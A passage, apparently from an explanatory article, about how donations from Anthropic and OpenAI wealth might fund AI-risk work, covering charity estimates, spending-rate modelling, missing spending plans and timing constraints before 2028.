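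Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two companies would generate about $370 billion for charity. Cook and Corlouer had assumed that about 15% of their donors' money would go to AI risk. The same share of $370 billion would be about $55 billion, nearly 14 times the $4 billion they started with. In their model, a funder with ten times the money spends a much larger share of it each year. Anyone who expects these donations has another reason to spend now, because the best projects may be short of money this year and have plenty in 2028.

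Nobody has yet explained how the largest new funds will spend their money. The OpenAI Foundation committed $250 million in May to studying AI's effects on jobs and the economy. But as of October, neither it nor Anthropic had published detailed plans for the rest of the money, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). Buying AI labour on the scale Cotra described still seems to be only a proposal discussed on podcasts.

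Timing may be a problem even for donors who like the idea. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Lifland and his colleagues think AI may surpass top experts before 2028. If it does, donors who wait for their shares before planning could have less than nine months to choose projects, sign contracts for computing and find people to check the results.
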